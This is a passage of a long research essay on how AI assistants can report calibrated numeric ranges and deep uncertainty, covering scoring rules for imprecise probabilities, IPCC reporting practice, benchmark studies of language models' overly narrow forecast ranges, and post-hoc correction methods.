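In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and warns it against deliberate vagueness and needless caveats. "Between 1 and 10 million subscribers" would be too vague, and "900 to 1,100" would convey far too much confidence. Either a 50% range or a 90% range would be acceptable if the model labeled it, so the guidance leaves the choice of level to the model.

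Under the 2025 Spec, the assistant would answer a plain question about the newsletter with something like "about 1,000, though it could easily be a few times higher or lower". If the owner asks how many booklets to order, the assistant can reply "about 3,600, because running out costs you much more than having some left over". That reply is based on the assistant's quantiles but doesn't quote a percentage, so it satisfies both the rule of thumb and the default wording.

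OpenAI has since rewritten the Spec. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In October it reorganized the document around five values and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. One of these values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that style should now depend more on users' preferences, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

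The October revision also covers how models should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what a user wants, which matters for the choice of level. If the owner mentioned the booklets last week and today asks only how many subscribers to expect, the assistant has a reason to give the 90th percentile along with the median.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz's (2026) main new criticism was that many of the examples added to the new version have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older example about extinct animals has the same weakness, since almost anyone can see that "127" is too precise. A more useful example would make the model choose between "100-150" and "50-500", first for a curious reader and then for someone with money at stake.

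## What should an assistant report when no single probability distribution is justified?

An assistant can choose which quantiles to report only if it has a single distribution, and sometimes it has two. Suppose the newsletter's owner asks how many subscribers it will have in ten years. Some newsletters stop growing once they reach the people who care about their subject. A model based on these gives a median of 2,000 subscribers and a 90% range of 879 to 4,552. At other newsletters, readers keep recruiting new readers, and a model based on those gives a median of 10,000 and a 90% range of 4,394 to 22,760. Both distributions are lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.5. The ranges barely overlap, and nothing the assistant knows about this newsletter favors either model.

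In 1921 the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people know the probabilities, as with dice, and "uncertainty" for cases where they have no sound basis for calculating them. For policy analysis, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines uncertainty as deep when analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, which model describes the forces at work, which probability distributions to give the model's variables, or how to value the outcomes.

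A single distribution can produce a wide range, so width alone doesn't show that uncertainty is deep. The 90% range for the newsletter's first year was wide, 193 to 5,180, but it came from one distribution, so each question about the count had one answer. For the tenth year, by contrast, the chance of more than 5,000 subscribers is 3% if growth levels off and 92% if it compounds.

### What a pooled range hides

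The assistant could average the two distributions with equal weights. The pooled 90% range is 1,054 to 18,980, with a median of 4,472. This range has merit because it has a 90% chance of containing the count whichever model is right.

The pooled median, 4,472, is much less useful. The chance of exceeding it is about 5% under one model and 95% under the other, so neither supports it as a middle estimate. Counts near it are also less likely than a reader would assume. The chance of a count between 3,600 and 5,600 is 10% in the pooled distribution, but it would be 20% in a single lognormal distribution with the same 90% range. If growth compounds, every count outside that range falls above 18,980, so an owner who prepared for that "95th percentile" would run short 10% of the time.

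The equal weights are also arbitrary. Weighting the leveling-off model four to one lowers the median to 2,344, and weighting the compounding model four to one raises it to 8,532. When the leveling-off model gets the larger weight, the 90% range is 929 to 14,015, which has only a 75% chance of containing the count if growth compounds.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

The assistant could instead report both distributions. Statisticians use the term "credal set" for a set of distributions that represents one state of belief. The lowest and highest probabilities in the set for an event are the event's lower and upper probabilities. De Finetti's definition of probability uses a single betting price, but the statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book is a standard work on the subject, allowed one price for buying and another for selling. If a ticket pays $1 when the newsletter passes 5,000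 subscribers, the assistant would buy it at 3 cents or less, sell it at 92 cents or more, and do neither at prices in between.

*Scoring imprecise credences*, by Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, describes an urn with ten balls. Three are red, and you know nothing about the colors of the other seven. The evidence supports a probability of at least 30% that the next ball drawn will be red, but no particular number above that. In another example, someone finds a coin near a factory that makes only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads a quarter of the time and one that lands heads three quarters of the time. The set of probabilities for heads then contains only 25% and 75%. The newsletter resembles the coin, since neither model supports a median between 2,000 and 10,000.

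For a numeric range, the equivalent is to put bounds on each quantile. The assistant could say that the 95th percentile is between 4,552 and 22,760, depending on the model.

### Why no ordinary score rewards an honest set

The interval score rewards honest quantiles, but no score can reward honest sets of probabilities in the same way. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued score is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. A score is strictly proper if the honest report beats every other report, with no ties.

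1. The score gives each report two penalties, one that applies if the event happens and one that applies if it doesn't.
2. If one report's penalties are no worse than another's in both cases, the forecaster has no reason to give the other, whatever it believes. To avoid this, any report with a smaller penalty in the first case must have a larger one in the second.
3. No two reports can then share the same first penalty, so that one number would be enough to identify the report.
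4. But a report consists of two numbers, the lower and upper probabilities, and no continuous rule can give every such pair its own single number. In the same way, a weather map must show the same temperature in more than one place. Some reports therefore share a first penalty, and one of them does at least as well as the other whatever happens.

Suppose a forecast's penalty is the squared error of its range's midpoint, plus an amount that grows with the range's width. "Exactly 50%" then scores better than "between 30% and 70%" whether or not the event happens, so a forecaster minimizing the penalty would never report a range. If width lowers the penalty instead, "between 0% and 100%" always scores better than both. If width has no effect, all three score the same because they have the same midpoint.

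The interval score avoids the problem because its bounds are quantiles of one distribution, and the outcome is a number that can fall inside or outside them. A range of probabilities for an event, such as 3% to 92%, can't be scored this way because the event either happens or doesn't, and neither result can fall within the range.

### Ways around the result

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler respond by giving up strictness. They argue that a rational forecaster must consider its own belief at least as good as any other, but may consider others equally good. They then prove that, under some further plausible conditions, any score that allows this gives a range of probabilities the same result as a single number inside the range, such as the midpoint. "Exactly 50%" and "between 0% and 100%" may therefore receive the same score.

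They accept this because they think imprecision reflects the quality of the evidence, which is separate from accuracy. Someone who has tossed a coin many times and found it fair has better evidence than someone who has never seen it, but the result of the next toss can't show which of them has better evidence. If they are right, a developer who wants an assistant to be honest about weak evidence has to examine the evidence as well as the outcomes. The developer can check this indirectly by seeing how far the assistant's estimates move when it gets new facts, since estimates based on weak evidence should usually move further.

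Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, keeps continuous scores, partly because the usual methods of training neural networks need them, and tolerates some misreporting. His scores penalize both accepting bets that lose and failing to accept bets that win. If someone offers the $1 ticket for 50 cents, an assistant with probabilities of 3% to 92% declines, and misses a 50-cent profit if the newsletter passes 5,000 subscribers. Konek argues that pushing an overly cautious forecaster towards a more informative report, or a reckless one towards a vaguer report, can be useful. That seems reasonable for officials who set the incentive and know its effect, but a user who doesn't know about it would take the assistant's report at face value.

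In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) argue against scoring a set of probabilities without specifying the decision it will be used for and how the data arise. They assume that the user chooses the action whose worst case across the reported set is least bad, and they score the report by its worst case. Under these assumptions, no report can score better than the true set, though others may score equally well. For one known decision, a single distribution is often enough.

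The newsletter shows why. The table gives expected interval scores on a log scale, where lower is better.

| Range labeled 90% | If growth levels off | If growth compounds |
|---|---|---|
| 879 to 4,552 | 2.1 | 17.6 |
| 4,394 to 22,760 | 17.6 | 2.1 |
| 1,054 to 18,980 (pooled) | 3.4 | 3.4 |

No range has a better worst case than the pooled one, so a cautious assistant judged only by this score could report that range and leave out the two models. The set matters when the assistant doesn't know which decision its report will inform. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that the true set does better than any rival report in at least one decision, though which decision may depend on the rival. They also show that the best-scoring forecast can be miscalibrated, so a developer may have to choose between a good score and calibration.

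Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, obtain a strictly proper score by adding randomness. After the assistant reports, the user draws weights for the two models at random, acts on the weighted average and pays the assistant a share of the proceeds. If the assistant had reported only the pooled distribution, the user would act on equal weights regardless of the draw, and the assistant would expect to earn less. The proof requires the assistant to use the drawn weights when it calculates its own expected pay, which an assistant that already leaned towards one model wouldn't do. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes the closest existing work on such scores as mainly theoretical, with no fully operational procedure.

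### The case for committing to a number

Someone who has to act can't act on two distributions at once. Suppose the owner must choose a ten-year contract with a mailing service.

| Contract | Cost if growth levels off | Cost if growth compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Small | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Large | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Small, with an option to expand | $14,000 | $44,000 |

The expandable contract has the lowest expected cost if the chance of compounding growth is anywhere between 20% and 87%. Lempert and colleagues call this kind of choice a robust strategy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many plausible futures. They recommend testing strategies against hundreds to millions of scenarios instead of optimizing for a best guess. When they applied this method to global sustainable development, they found no robust fixed strategy, so they turned to strategies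 that adapt as information arrives. A robust choice requires less precise probabilities, but the owner must still rule some out, because someone who thought the chance of compounding growth was 10% should take the small contract.

Vague reports are also hard to check. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts a set of probability ranges as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. A forecaster who gave "3% to 92%" for each of 100 events would pass if anywhere from 3 to 92 of them happened, and one who always said "0% to 100%" could never fail. Verbal forecasts are even harder to check. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* notes that measuring accuracy generally requires clearly described events and numerical probabilities, but most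 published forecasts describe events imprecisely and express certainty vaguely.

Vagueness also discards information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They rounded the probabilities to coarser scales, including the seven categories that US intelligence agencies recommend and the three implied by "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the loss didn't depend on extreme probabilities or short time horizons.

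Friedman and colleagues also describe how vague wording misled President Kennedy before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. His military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were favorable.

This is good evidence that people can judge probabilities more finely than verbal categories allow, even without a statistical model. It is weaker evidence about a newsletter's tenth year, because the study only included questions that could be settled within a few years. The study also compared fine probabilities with coarse ones, rather than a single probability with a set of probabilities.

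The economist Charles Manski criticizes official forecasts for "incredible certitude", his term for exact conclusions that rest on assumptions the evidence doesn't support. One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office's 2010 prediction that health care reform would reduce the federal deficit by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave a single figure even though the law's effects depended on how millions of people and firms would respond. Manski recommends first reporting the bounds that the data alone imply, then showing how each assumption narrows them.

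Suppose an assistant finds a survey of the publishers of 100 newsletters launched ten years ago. Eighty publishers replied, and 40 of their newsletters have more than 5,000 subscribers. The share among all 100 is therefore between 40% and 60%. Reporting "50%" assumes that the other 20 newsletters resemble these 80, but many of them may have closed.

Friedman's evidence and Manski's complaint are compatible, because an assistant can give a precise probability as its judgement while also stating the assumptions behind it and the bounds that hold without them. Friedman and colleagues note that probability and confidence differ in principle. For example, most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and be highly confident in that figure.

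### How the IPCC reports climate sensitivity

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has separate scales for likelihood and confidence. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high and reflects the strength of the evidence and how well different lines of evidence agree.

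Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In its fifth report (2013), the IPCC gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C but no best estimate, because the lines of evidence disagreed. By its sixth report (2021), it could combine better evidence about clouds, recorded warming and ancient climates. It gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, with high confidence in the 2°C bound but only medium confidence in the 5°C bound.

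The newer ranges are close to what a single distribution would give. A lognormal distribution with a 90% range of 2 to 5°C has a 66% range of about 2.4 to 4.1°C. The IPCC therefore came close to committing to one distribution, and used confidence ratings to show that it was less sure of the upper tail. But "likely" means *at least* 66%, so a range with a 95% chance of being right also counts as "likely". Counting misses could therefore reveal only ranges that were too narrow, not ones that were too wide.

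The IPCC treats future emissions differently, because they depend on political and economic choices that nobody has made yet. It gives a separate range of warming for each of five main scenarios but doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. For the last two decades of this century, the very likely range of warming since the late nineteenth century is 1.3 to 2.4°C in a low-emissions scenario and 3.3 to 5.7°C in the highest one. Combining the scenarios into one range would hide how much warming depends on policy. But leaving out their probabilities can also mislead readers. In 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that many people were treating the highest scenario as the expected one.

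### What an assistant can copy

The most useful practice to copy is giving a range for each scenario. For the tenth year, the assistant could say, "If growth levels off, there's a 90% chance of 900 to 4,600 subscribers. If readers keep recruiting others, it's 4,400 to 23,000. I can't tell yet which is more likely, but your growth in the third year should help." If the owner needs one range, the assistant can add the pooled range and explain that it weights the two scenarios equally.

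The assistant needs to distinguish the scenarios by a condition that doesn't depend on the final count. Otherwise it could excuse any wrong estimate by saying that the other scenario must have happened. "If you add fewer than 200 subscribers in the third year" would be a suitable condition, because the owner can check it long before the tenth year.

An assistant can also state its confidence in a model separately from the range the model gives. For example, it could tell a newsletter's owner, "This 90% range assumes that your newsletter grows like the 12 newsletters I found figures for, and I have low confidence in that." The owner then knows what could make the range wrong. The assistant should also keep the percentage beside any verbal label. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models assign higher probabilities than people do to both positively and negatively worded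 phrases, so a language model's "unlikely" may mean a higher probability than the reader assumes.

When a trend may break, the assistant should widen the tails of its distribution. Suppose it accepts the leveling-off model but sees a 10% chance that something will disrupt the newsletter's growth, such as a platform closing or a celebrity recommendation. If that happens, the median stays the same but the log standard deviation is 1.5 instead of 0.5.

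| Stated level | No break possible | 10% chance of a break |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 879 to 4,552 | 760 to 5,250 |
| 98% | 625 to 6,400 | 290 to 13,700 |

Allowing for the possible break barely changes the 90% range but more than doubles the upper bound of the 98% range. An assistant that checked only how often its 90% ranges contained the true value could easily miss this difference, including on the series with breaks in growth discussed in the next section. An owner who asks for the largest audience the newsletter might have to serve needs the wider 98% range, even if it makes little difference to the budget for an ordinary year.

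## How well do language models set their ranges now?

Language models, like people, mostly give ranges that are too narrow. In April 2026, Qin and Andriushchenko published results for 11 models on 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, such as how large the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply would be. The answers were due to become known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each model could search about 320,000 articles from earlier in 2025 before giving a median and a 90% range. No model's ranges contained 90% of the answers.

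| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

The 90% ranges in the table missed the true value two to four times as often as they should have. With 1,000 questions, chance could move each figure by about 3 percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the shortfall from 90% but enough to leave the order of the top few models in doubt. Yaniv and Foster's students did worse, giving 95% ranges that contained the true value 43% of the time, though they answered different questions and had to rely on memory.

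Some of the questions were easier than real forecasts. Two of the three examples that Qin and Andriushchenko print had answers before September 2025. Governments agreed on $300 billion a year for climate finance in November 2024, and the death toll of the June 2025 Air India crash reached 260 within weeks. If many other questions are like these, the models' coverage on real forecasts is lower than the table suggests. Coverage was about 86% when a model finished after one round of searching and 65% when it took five. Qin and Andriushchenko think the questions that took more rounds were harder, which seems right, since a model can stop searching once it finds the answer.

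Models did worst on large numbers. Most covered more than 80% of the answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several covered less than half of those above 100,000. Sorting questions by their true answers exaggerates such a trend (see the first section), but only slightly when the answers span many orders of magnitude, so most of the drop is probably real.

The interval scores were also poor. Opus 4.6 averaged 7.0 on the logarithmic version of the score, where lower is better. A calibrated assistant would average 4.13 if every question were as uncertain as the newsletter's first year, for which the 90% range spans a factor of 27. To average 7.0 with beliefs of the same shape, it would need ranges that span a factor of about 260. Few questions about the news are that uncertain, so much of Opus 4.6's score probably comes from true values that fell outside its ranges.

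### What changes a model's ranges

Naming a confidence level in the prompt improves coverage. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75.3% when the prompt named a level and 68.2% when it didn't, and Opus 4.6's was 73.6% and 67.0%. A reader who treats an unlabeled range as nearly certain will be wrong about a third of the time. GPT-5.1's range for Montreal's population, mentioned earlier, was unlabeled. It ran from about 4.52 to 4.96 million and was described only as "plausible".

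Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. The models gave wider ranges at higher confidence levels, which people barely do, but the ranges contained the true value too rarely at every level, and the shortfall grew with the level. Asking for a higher level is therefore not a reliable way to get ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time.

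Longer reasoning helped some models. Between the lowest and highest effort settings, coverage rose from 65.4% to 72.6% for Opus 4.5, from 69.9% to 72.7% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 63.1% to 65.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Interval scores improved for all three. GPT-5.1's coverage was highest at medium effort, at 78.4%, and fell to 76.0% at high effort. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that more reasoning can make an already capable model overconfident.

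In these tests of reasoning effort, the models saw a short background note but couldn't search. Comparing these results with the main results suggests that searching can make ranges too narrow. GPT-5.1's ranges contained 74.6% of the answers with search and at least 76.0% without it at every effort setting. Sonnet 4.5's contained 68.0% with search and at least 69.9% without. Search helped weaker models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 the most. An assistant that has just read several articles may overestimate how much it has learned from them.

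### Does width show how uncertain a model is?

Ranges that are too narrow can still be useful if the model widens them when it knows less. Qin and Andriushchenko checked for this by comparing the width of each range with the error of its midpoint, both divided by the true value. For all 11 models, relative width rose with relative error, though much more consistently for some than for others. They conclude that models adjust their ranges to the question's difficulty.

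That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison would show some upward trend even for a model that never adjusted its ranges. Suppose a model answers "193 to 5,180" for every newsletter. If one newsletter gets 500 subscribers, the relative width is 10 and the relative error is 4.4. If another gets 2,000, the relative width is 2.5 and the relative error is 0.3. Both are larger for the first newsletter only because they are divided by a smaller true value. Dividing by the model's own median instead would remove most of this effect.

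Sonnet 4.5 seems to have given wide ranges that still missed the answer. Its coverage was 68.0%, and its interval score was poor for a model with that coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko interpret the results this way, but narrow ranges that missed by a long way would also produce a poor score. Widening helps a model whose ranges are well centered but too narrow, while a model whose ranges are in the wrong place needs better estimates. GPT-5.1, by contrast, covered slightly fewer answers than GPT-5.4 but had a clearly better interval score.

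*OpenEstimate*, a benchmark of 178 statistics from real-world data, also found that models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. Models had to give whole distributions, which were about as informative as a sample of five data points. For the newsletter, that would be like knowing the first-year counts of five similar newsletters. If the counts had a log standard deviation of 1, five of them would locate the typical count to within a factor of about two either way, with 90% confidence. That would help an owner who knows nothing about such counts, but it would add little if the owner could find 50 real ones.

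### Growth that speeds up and then breaks

Newer models in the same family generally had better coverage in Qin and Andriushchenko's test. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found an exception to this trend. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on series that grow faster and faster and may then collapse. The models gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. Merrill and colleagues scored these with the CRPS and compared the scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability.

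The clearest test used 50 simulated epidemics. Each model saw 60 days of rising infections as unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. In every epidemic, a public health measure later cut transmission, so cases peaked and fell. More capable models made worse forecasts of these epidemics, but better forecasts when the series grew in a straight line before dropping. The table gives the rank correlation between capability and forecast quality, which is 1 if more capable models always forecast better and −1 if they always forecast worse.

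| Series | Correlation of capability with forecast quality |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth, then a drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, three years after 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza | +0.14 |

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew the growth trend in each had broken, so those results show that the failure can happen but not how often. The measles data are a broader test, covering 1,339 seasons in individual states between 1928 and 1962, but the result is less certain. Without the three Mistral models, the correlation at 16 weeks weakens from −0.40 to −0.20, a value that could easily be due to chance.

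A separate experiment with Meta's Llama 3.1 models suggests that both size and training are causes. Merrill and colleagues compared the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions before and after the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each model was given a series of numbers to continue. At 210 days, post-training made the error at least ten times larger on 41% of the simulated epidemics for the smaller model and on 63% for the larger one. It never increased the error that much on the straight-line series. The larger model was also worse than the smaller one before post-training.

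Telling the models what the numbers represented had mixed effects. Naming the country and start date moved the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the country and period made no difference for hyperinflation, even though four of the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly what had been happening to each economy. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize them, but it then followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

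A developer who tests a model only on yes-or-no forecasts could miss a serious fault in its ranges. On a strategy game described below, Merrill and colleagues converted the models' percentiles into probabilities that the outcome would exceed a threshold, and scored those with the quadratic score. More capable models did better by this score, with a correlation of +0.50, but worse by the CRPS of the same forecasts, with a correlation of −0.51. The quadratic score for a single threshold has a maximum penalty, so an upper percentile that is a thousand times too high can receive no larger a penalty than one that is twice too high.

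### Newer models in simulated worlds

In November 2026, a team with some of the same members reported what looks like the opposite trend. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on three simulators: Micropolis, an open-source version of the game SimCity; FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete; and Starsim, a model of disease spread. They stopped each simulation, gave the models a written report on the simulated world, and asked what would happen next.

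Lee and colleagues then replayed each world about 1,000 times from the same point with different random events. This produced a distribution of outcomes to compare with each forecast, whereas the real world provides only one outcome. *ForecastBench-Sim* (June 2026), an earlier version that used only FreeCiv, scored each question against a single continuation. It also warned that skill at forecasting these games, where opponents follow fixed rules, might not transfer to worlds with adaptive, human-like adversaries.

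On numeric questions, more capable models did better in all three simulators.

| Simulator | Examples of what models forecast | Correlation of capability with forecast quality | Models that beat a simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis | Population, traffic, crime | +0.82 | 11 of 24 |
| Starsim | New infections | +0.75 | 19 of 24 |
| FreeCiv | Cities, technologies, conquests | +0.59 | 0 of 24 |

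The baseline adds the changes seen in other simulated worlds to the current value. It had an advantage because the models didn't see those worlds, but the gap in FreeCiv was still large. The best model's average error, beyond what chance made unavoidable, was nearly six times the baseline's.

In Starsim, Lee and colleagues also calculated a forecast from the standard epidemic equations, using only numbers in the report. The forecast for each question was a single number with no range, yet it had a better CRPS than 17 of the 24 models. It was within 12% of the true median on every question, so those models' scores suffered more from a misplaced center than they benefited from a range. An assistant that can run such a calculation should do so before choosing how wide to make its range.

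The models' 90% ranges for FreeCiv were again too narrow, containing between 22% and 77% of outcomes. Lee and colleagues note that badly centered ranges could also cause such low coverage.

Lee and colleagues included newer models than the other tests did, among them Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable, the most capable by the Epoch index, made the best numeric forecasts in Micropolis but came 13th in FreeCiv. GPT-5.6 Sol came third in Micropolis and first in FreeCiv. Each model ran at the lowest reasoning setting it allowed, so longer reasoning might improve some of these results.

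The prompt also affected accuracy. In Micropolis, revised instructions, which included a warning that ranges lose points for being too narrow or too wide, reduced the average error from 0.065 to 0.055. Removing the city's history from the report raised it from 0.065 to 0.115. In FreeCiv, the average error was 0.52 when models answered one question at a time and 0.65 when they answered up to 20 together, although the two runs also differed in other ways. If the same holds for an assistant, users could get better ranges by supplying past figures and asking for fewer than 20 estimates at once.

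### Are the upper quantiles too high or too low?

The two papers seem to disagree about the upper end of the range. Merrill and colleagues blame upper quantiles that are too high, while Lee and colleagues report that they are too low. Both teams use the same 1,339 measles seasons, and each selected 28 models by the same rule, so they are probably analyzing the same forecasts. Lee and colleagues' measles figures therefore don't describe the newer models in their simulator tests.

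Lee and colleagues found that measles cases exceeded the models' 75th percentile 60.4% of the time at 2 weeks and 82.3% at 20 weeks, instead of at most 25%. Similarly, an appendix to the May paper reports that only 21% of outcomes at 16 weeks fell below the models' 90th percentile. Together, the papers imply that about 90% of outcomes at 16 weeks were above the median and 85% were above the 75th percentile. The models usually set their upper quantiles much too low. More capable models set them higher and came closer to the right frequency.

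A few forecasts that were far too high may better explain why more capable models had a worse CRPS than the explanation Merrill and colleagues give. Several models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while good ones averaged around 400. Merrill and colleagues say that the more capable models' high upper quantiles worsened their scores in the many ordinary seasons, when cases stayed near the median. That is hard to reconcile with 90% of outcomes lying above the median.

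Suppose cases reach 500 in each of 100 seasons. One model always puts the 90th percentile at 200, so its pinball loss is 0.9 × 300, or 270, per season. Another puts it at 600 in 99 seasons, for a loss of 10 each, but extrapolates the trend to 10 million in the last season and loses about 1 million. Its average loss is about 10,000, even though its 90th percentile was never too low. The second model would do better on a count of misses but worse on the CRPS. A logarithmic score would penalize its one huge error much less.

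The effect of labels supports this explanation. When Merrill and colleagues told the models that the numbers described a communicable disease, the correlation between capability and forecast quality at 20 weeks rose from −0.50 to −0.08. Lee and colleagues found that labels increased the share of outcomes above the forecasts' 75th percentile from 85.5% to 91.8%. Labels seem to have lowered the upper quantiles, which would prevent some absurd forecasts but make ordinary forecasts miss more often.

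The 82.3% figure probably overstates how often models would fail in ordinary use. Merrill and colleagues present the measles seasons as a natural sample, but Lee and colleagues describe the task as selected. It includes only sizable outbreaks, and the researchers looked at the whole season to find a peak, then started the forecasts before it. A careful forecaster who saw 12 weeks of unlabeled numbers wouldn't know that a surge was coming, so their upper quantiles would often have been too low as well. In FreeCiv, where nobody picked the starting point this way, outcomes still exceeded the 75th percentile between 56% and 69% of the time. The exception was the number of completed wonders (special buildings), which exceeded it only 8% of the time at the longest horizon.

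The findings on capability conflict partly because the teams asked different questions. In May, the correlation for FreeCiv's longest forecasts was −0.42. Much of it came from the civilizations' treasuries, because they fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of worlds. Excluding treasuries shrank a comparable correlation from −0.50 to −0.26, a value that could be due to chance. The numeric questions in the November test leave out treasuries and mostly cover quantities that grew strongly. A model that expects growth to continue does well on such questions and badly on treasuries.

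The epidemic results differ for a similar reason. The May models received numbers without context and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The Starsim forecasts extend only 40 days, and the report says that the numbers describe an infection in a town of 5,000 people, so a prediction of a million infections would be unreasonable.

The November results are the better evidence for FreeCiv, because they compare forecasts with many replays and cover newer models. Lee and colleagues didn't retest COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation or unlabeled epidemics, so the November results don't replace the May findings on those subjects. The May findings cover models up to Opus 4.6, and it's uncertain whether newer models have the same fault.

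An assistant can set upper bounds that are usually too low but occasionally absurdly high. Doubling every upper bound would help with the low ones but make the absurd ones worse. Suppose a newsletter has 1,000 subscribers and is growing by 10% a month. At that rate, it would have about 304,000 in five years. An assistant that knows only the monthly counts might set its upper bound near that figure. If the owner adds that the newsletter covers a town of 20,000 people, the assistant has a reason to set the bound far lower.

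## Can a model's ranges be corrected after it has produced them?

If a model's ranges are consistently too narrow, a developer can correct them without changing the model. The developer compares past ranges with the true answers, works out how much wider they should have been, and widens new ranges by that amount. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tried this on FermiEval, a set of rough-estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. In one question, the model estimates how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Every answer is a whole power of ten, written as its exponent, so the answer of 10^13 pennies is given as 13. The team fitted corrections on 500 questions and tested them on another 500.

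The tests covered three small models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model, which the paper calls Grok 3 Mini in the text and Grok 4 Fast in the results. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely raised coverage. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% at a stated level of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The larger models in the previous section also fell short of their stated levels, but they widened their ranges when the level rose.

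### A slice of the distribution

To explain the flat coverage, Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model bases each reply on only a slice of its full probability distribution, which they call a "perception tunnel". The slice holds a fixed share β of the probability, and its position changes at random from reply to reply. The model reports the quantiles of the slice as if they were quantiles of the whole, so its coverage would be β times the stated level. With β at 0.65, coverage would be about 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, which roughly fits GPT-4o-mini.

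Suppose a model's full belief about the newsletter again has a median of 1,000 and a true 90% range of 193 to 5,180. With a β of 0.65, the model might answer "158 to 1,349" in one reply and "742 to 6,328" in another, and label both 90%. Asking many times, then taking the 5th percentile of all the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of all the upper bounds, corrects this. The lower bounds would be spread evenly between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of the full belief. Their 5th percentile would therefore fall at 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, which is the 5th percentile of the full belief, or 193. The same result holds for any β.

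Epstein and colleagues proved that this estimator works if their hypothesis is true, but they didn't test it. The estimator also needs many replies. For a 99% range, it uses the 0.5th percentile of the lower bounds, which would take at least 200 replies to estimate. The hypothesis would be easy to check, because it implies that the bounds vary a lot between replies. A model that gave the same range every time and still missed a third of the answers would refute it.

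Some of the misses look too large to be explained by a missing tail alone. GPT-4o-mini's average interval score, measured in powers of ten, was 27.9 at the 90% level and 237.6 at the 99% level. Each power of ten by which a range misses the correct answer adds 20 points at the 90% level and 200 at the 99% level. If the model gave much the same ranges at both levels, they were about 4.6 powers of ten wide on average, and when they missed, the correct answer was about three powers of ten outside the range. A few enormous errors may account for much of that average. Still, a model that is wrong by a factor of a thousand has probably misunderstood the question or miscalculated, and it may make the same mistake if asked again.

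### Adding a margin

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, works regardless of why the ranges miss the true answers. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) describes the version that corrects ranges. It requires a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers that the model didn't learn from.

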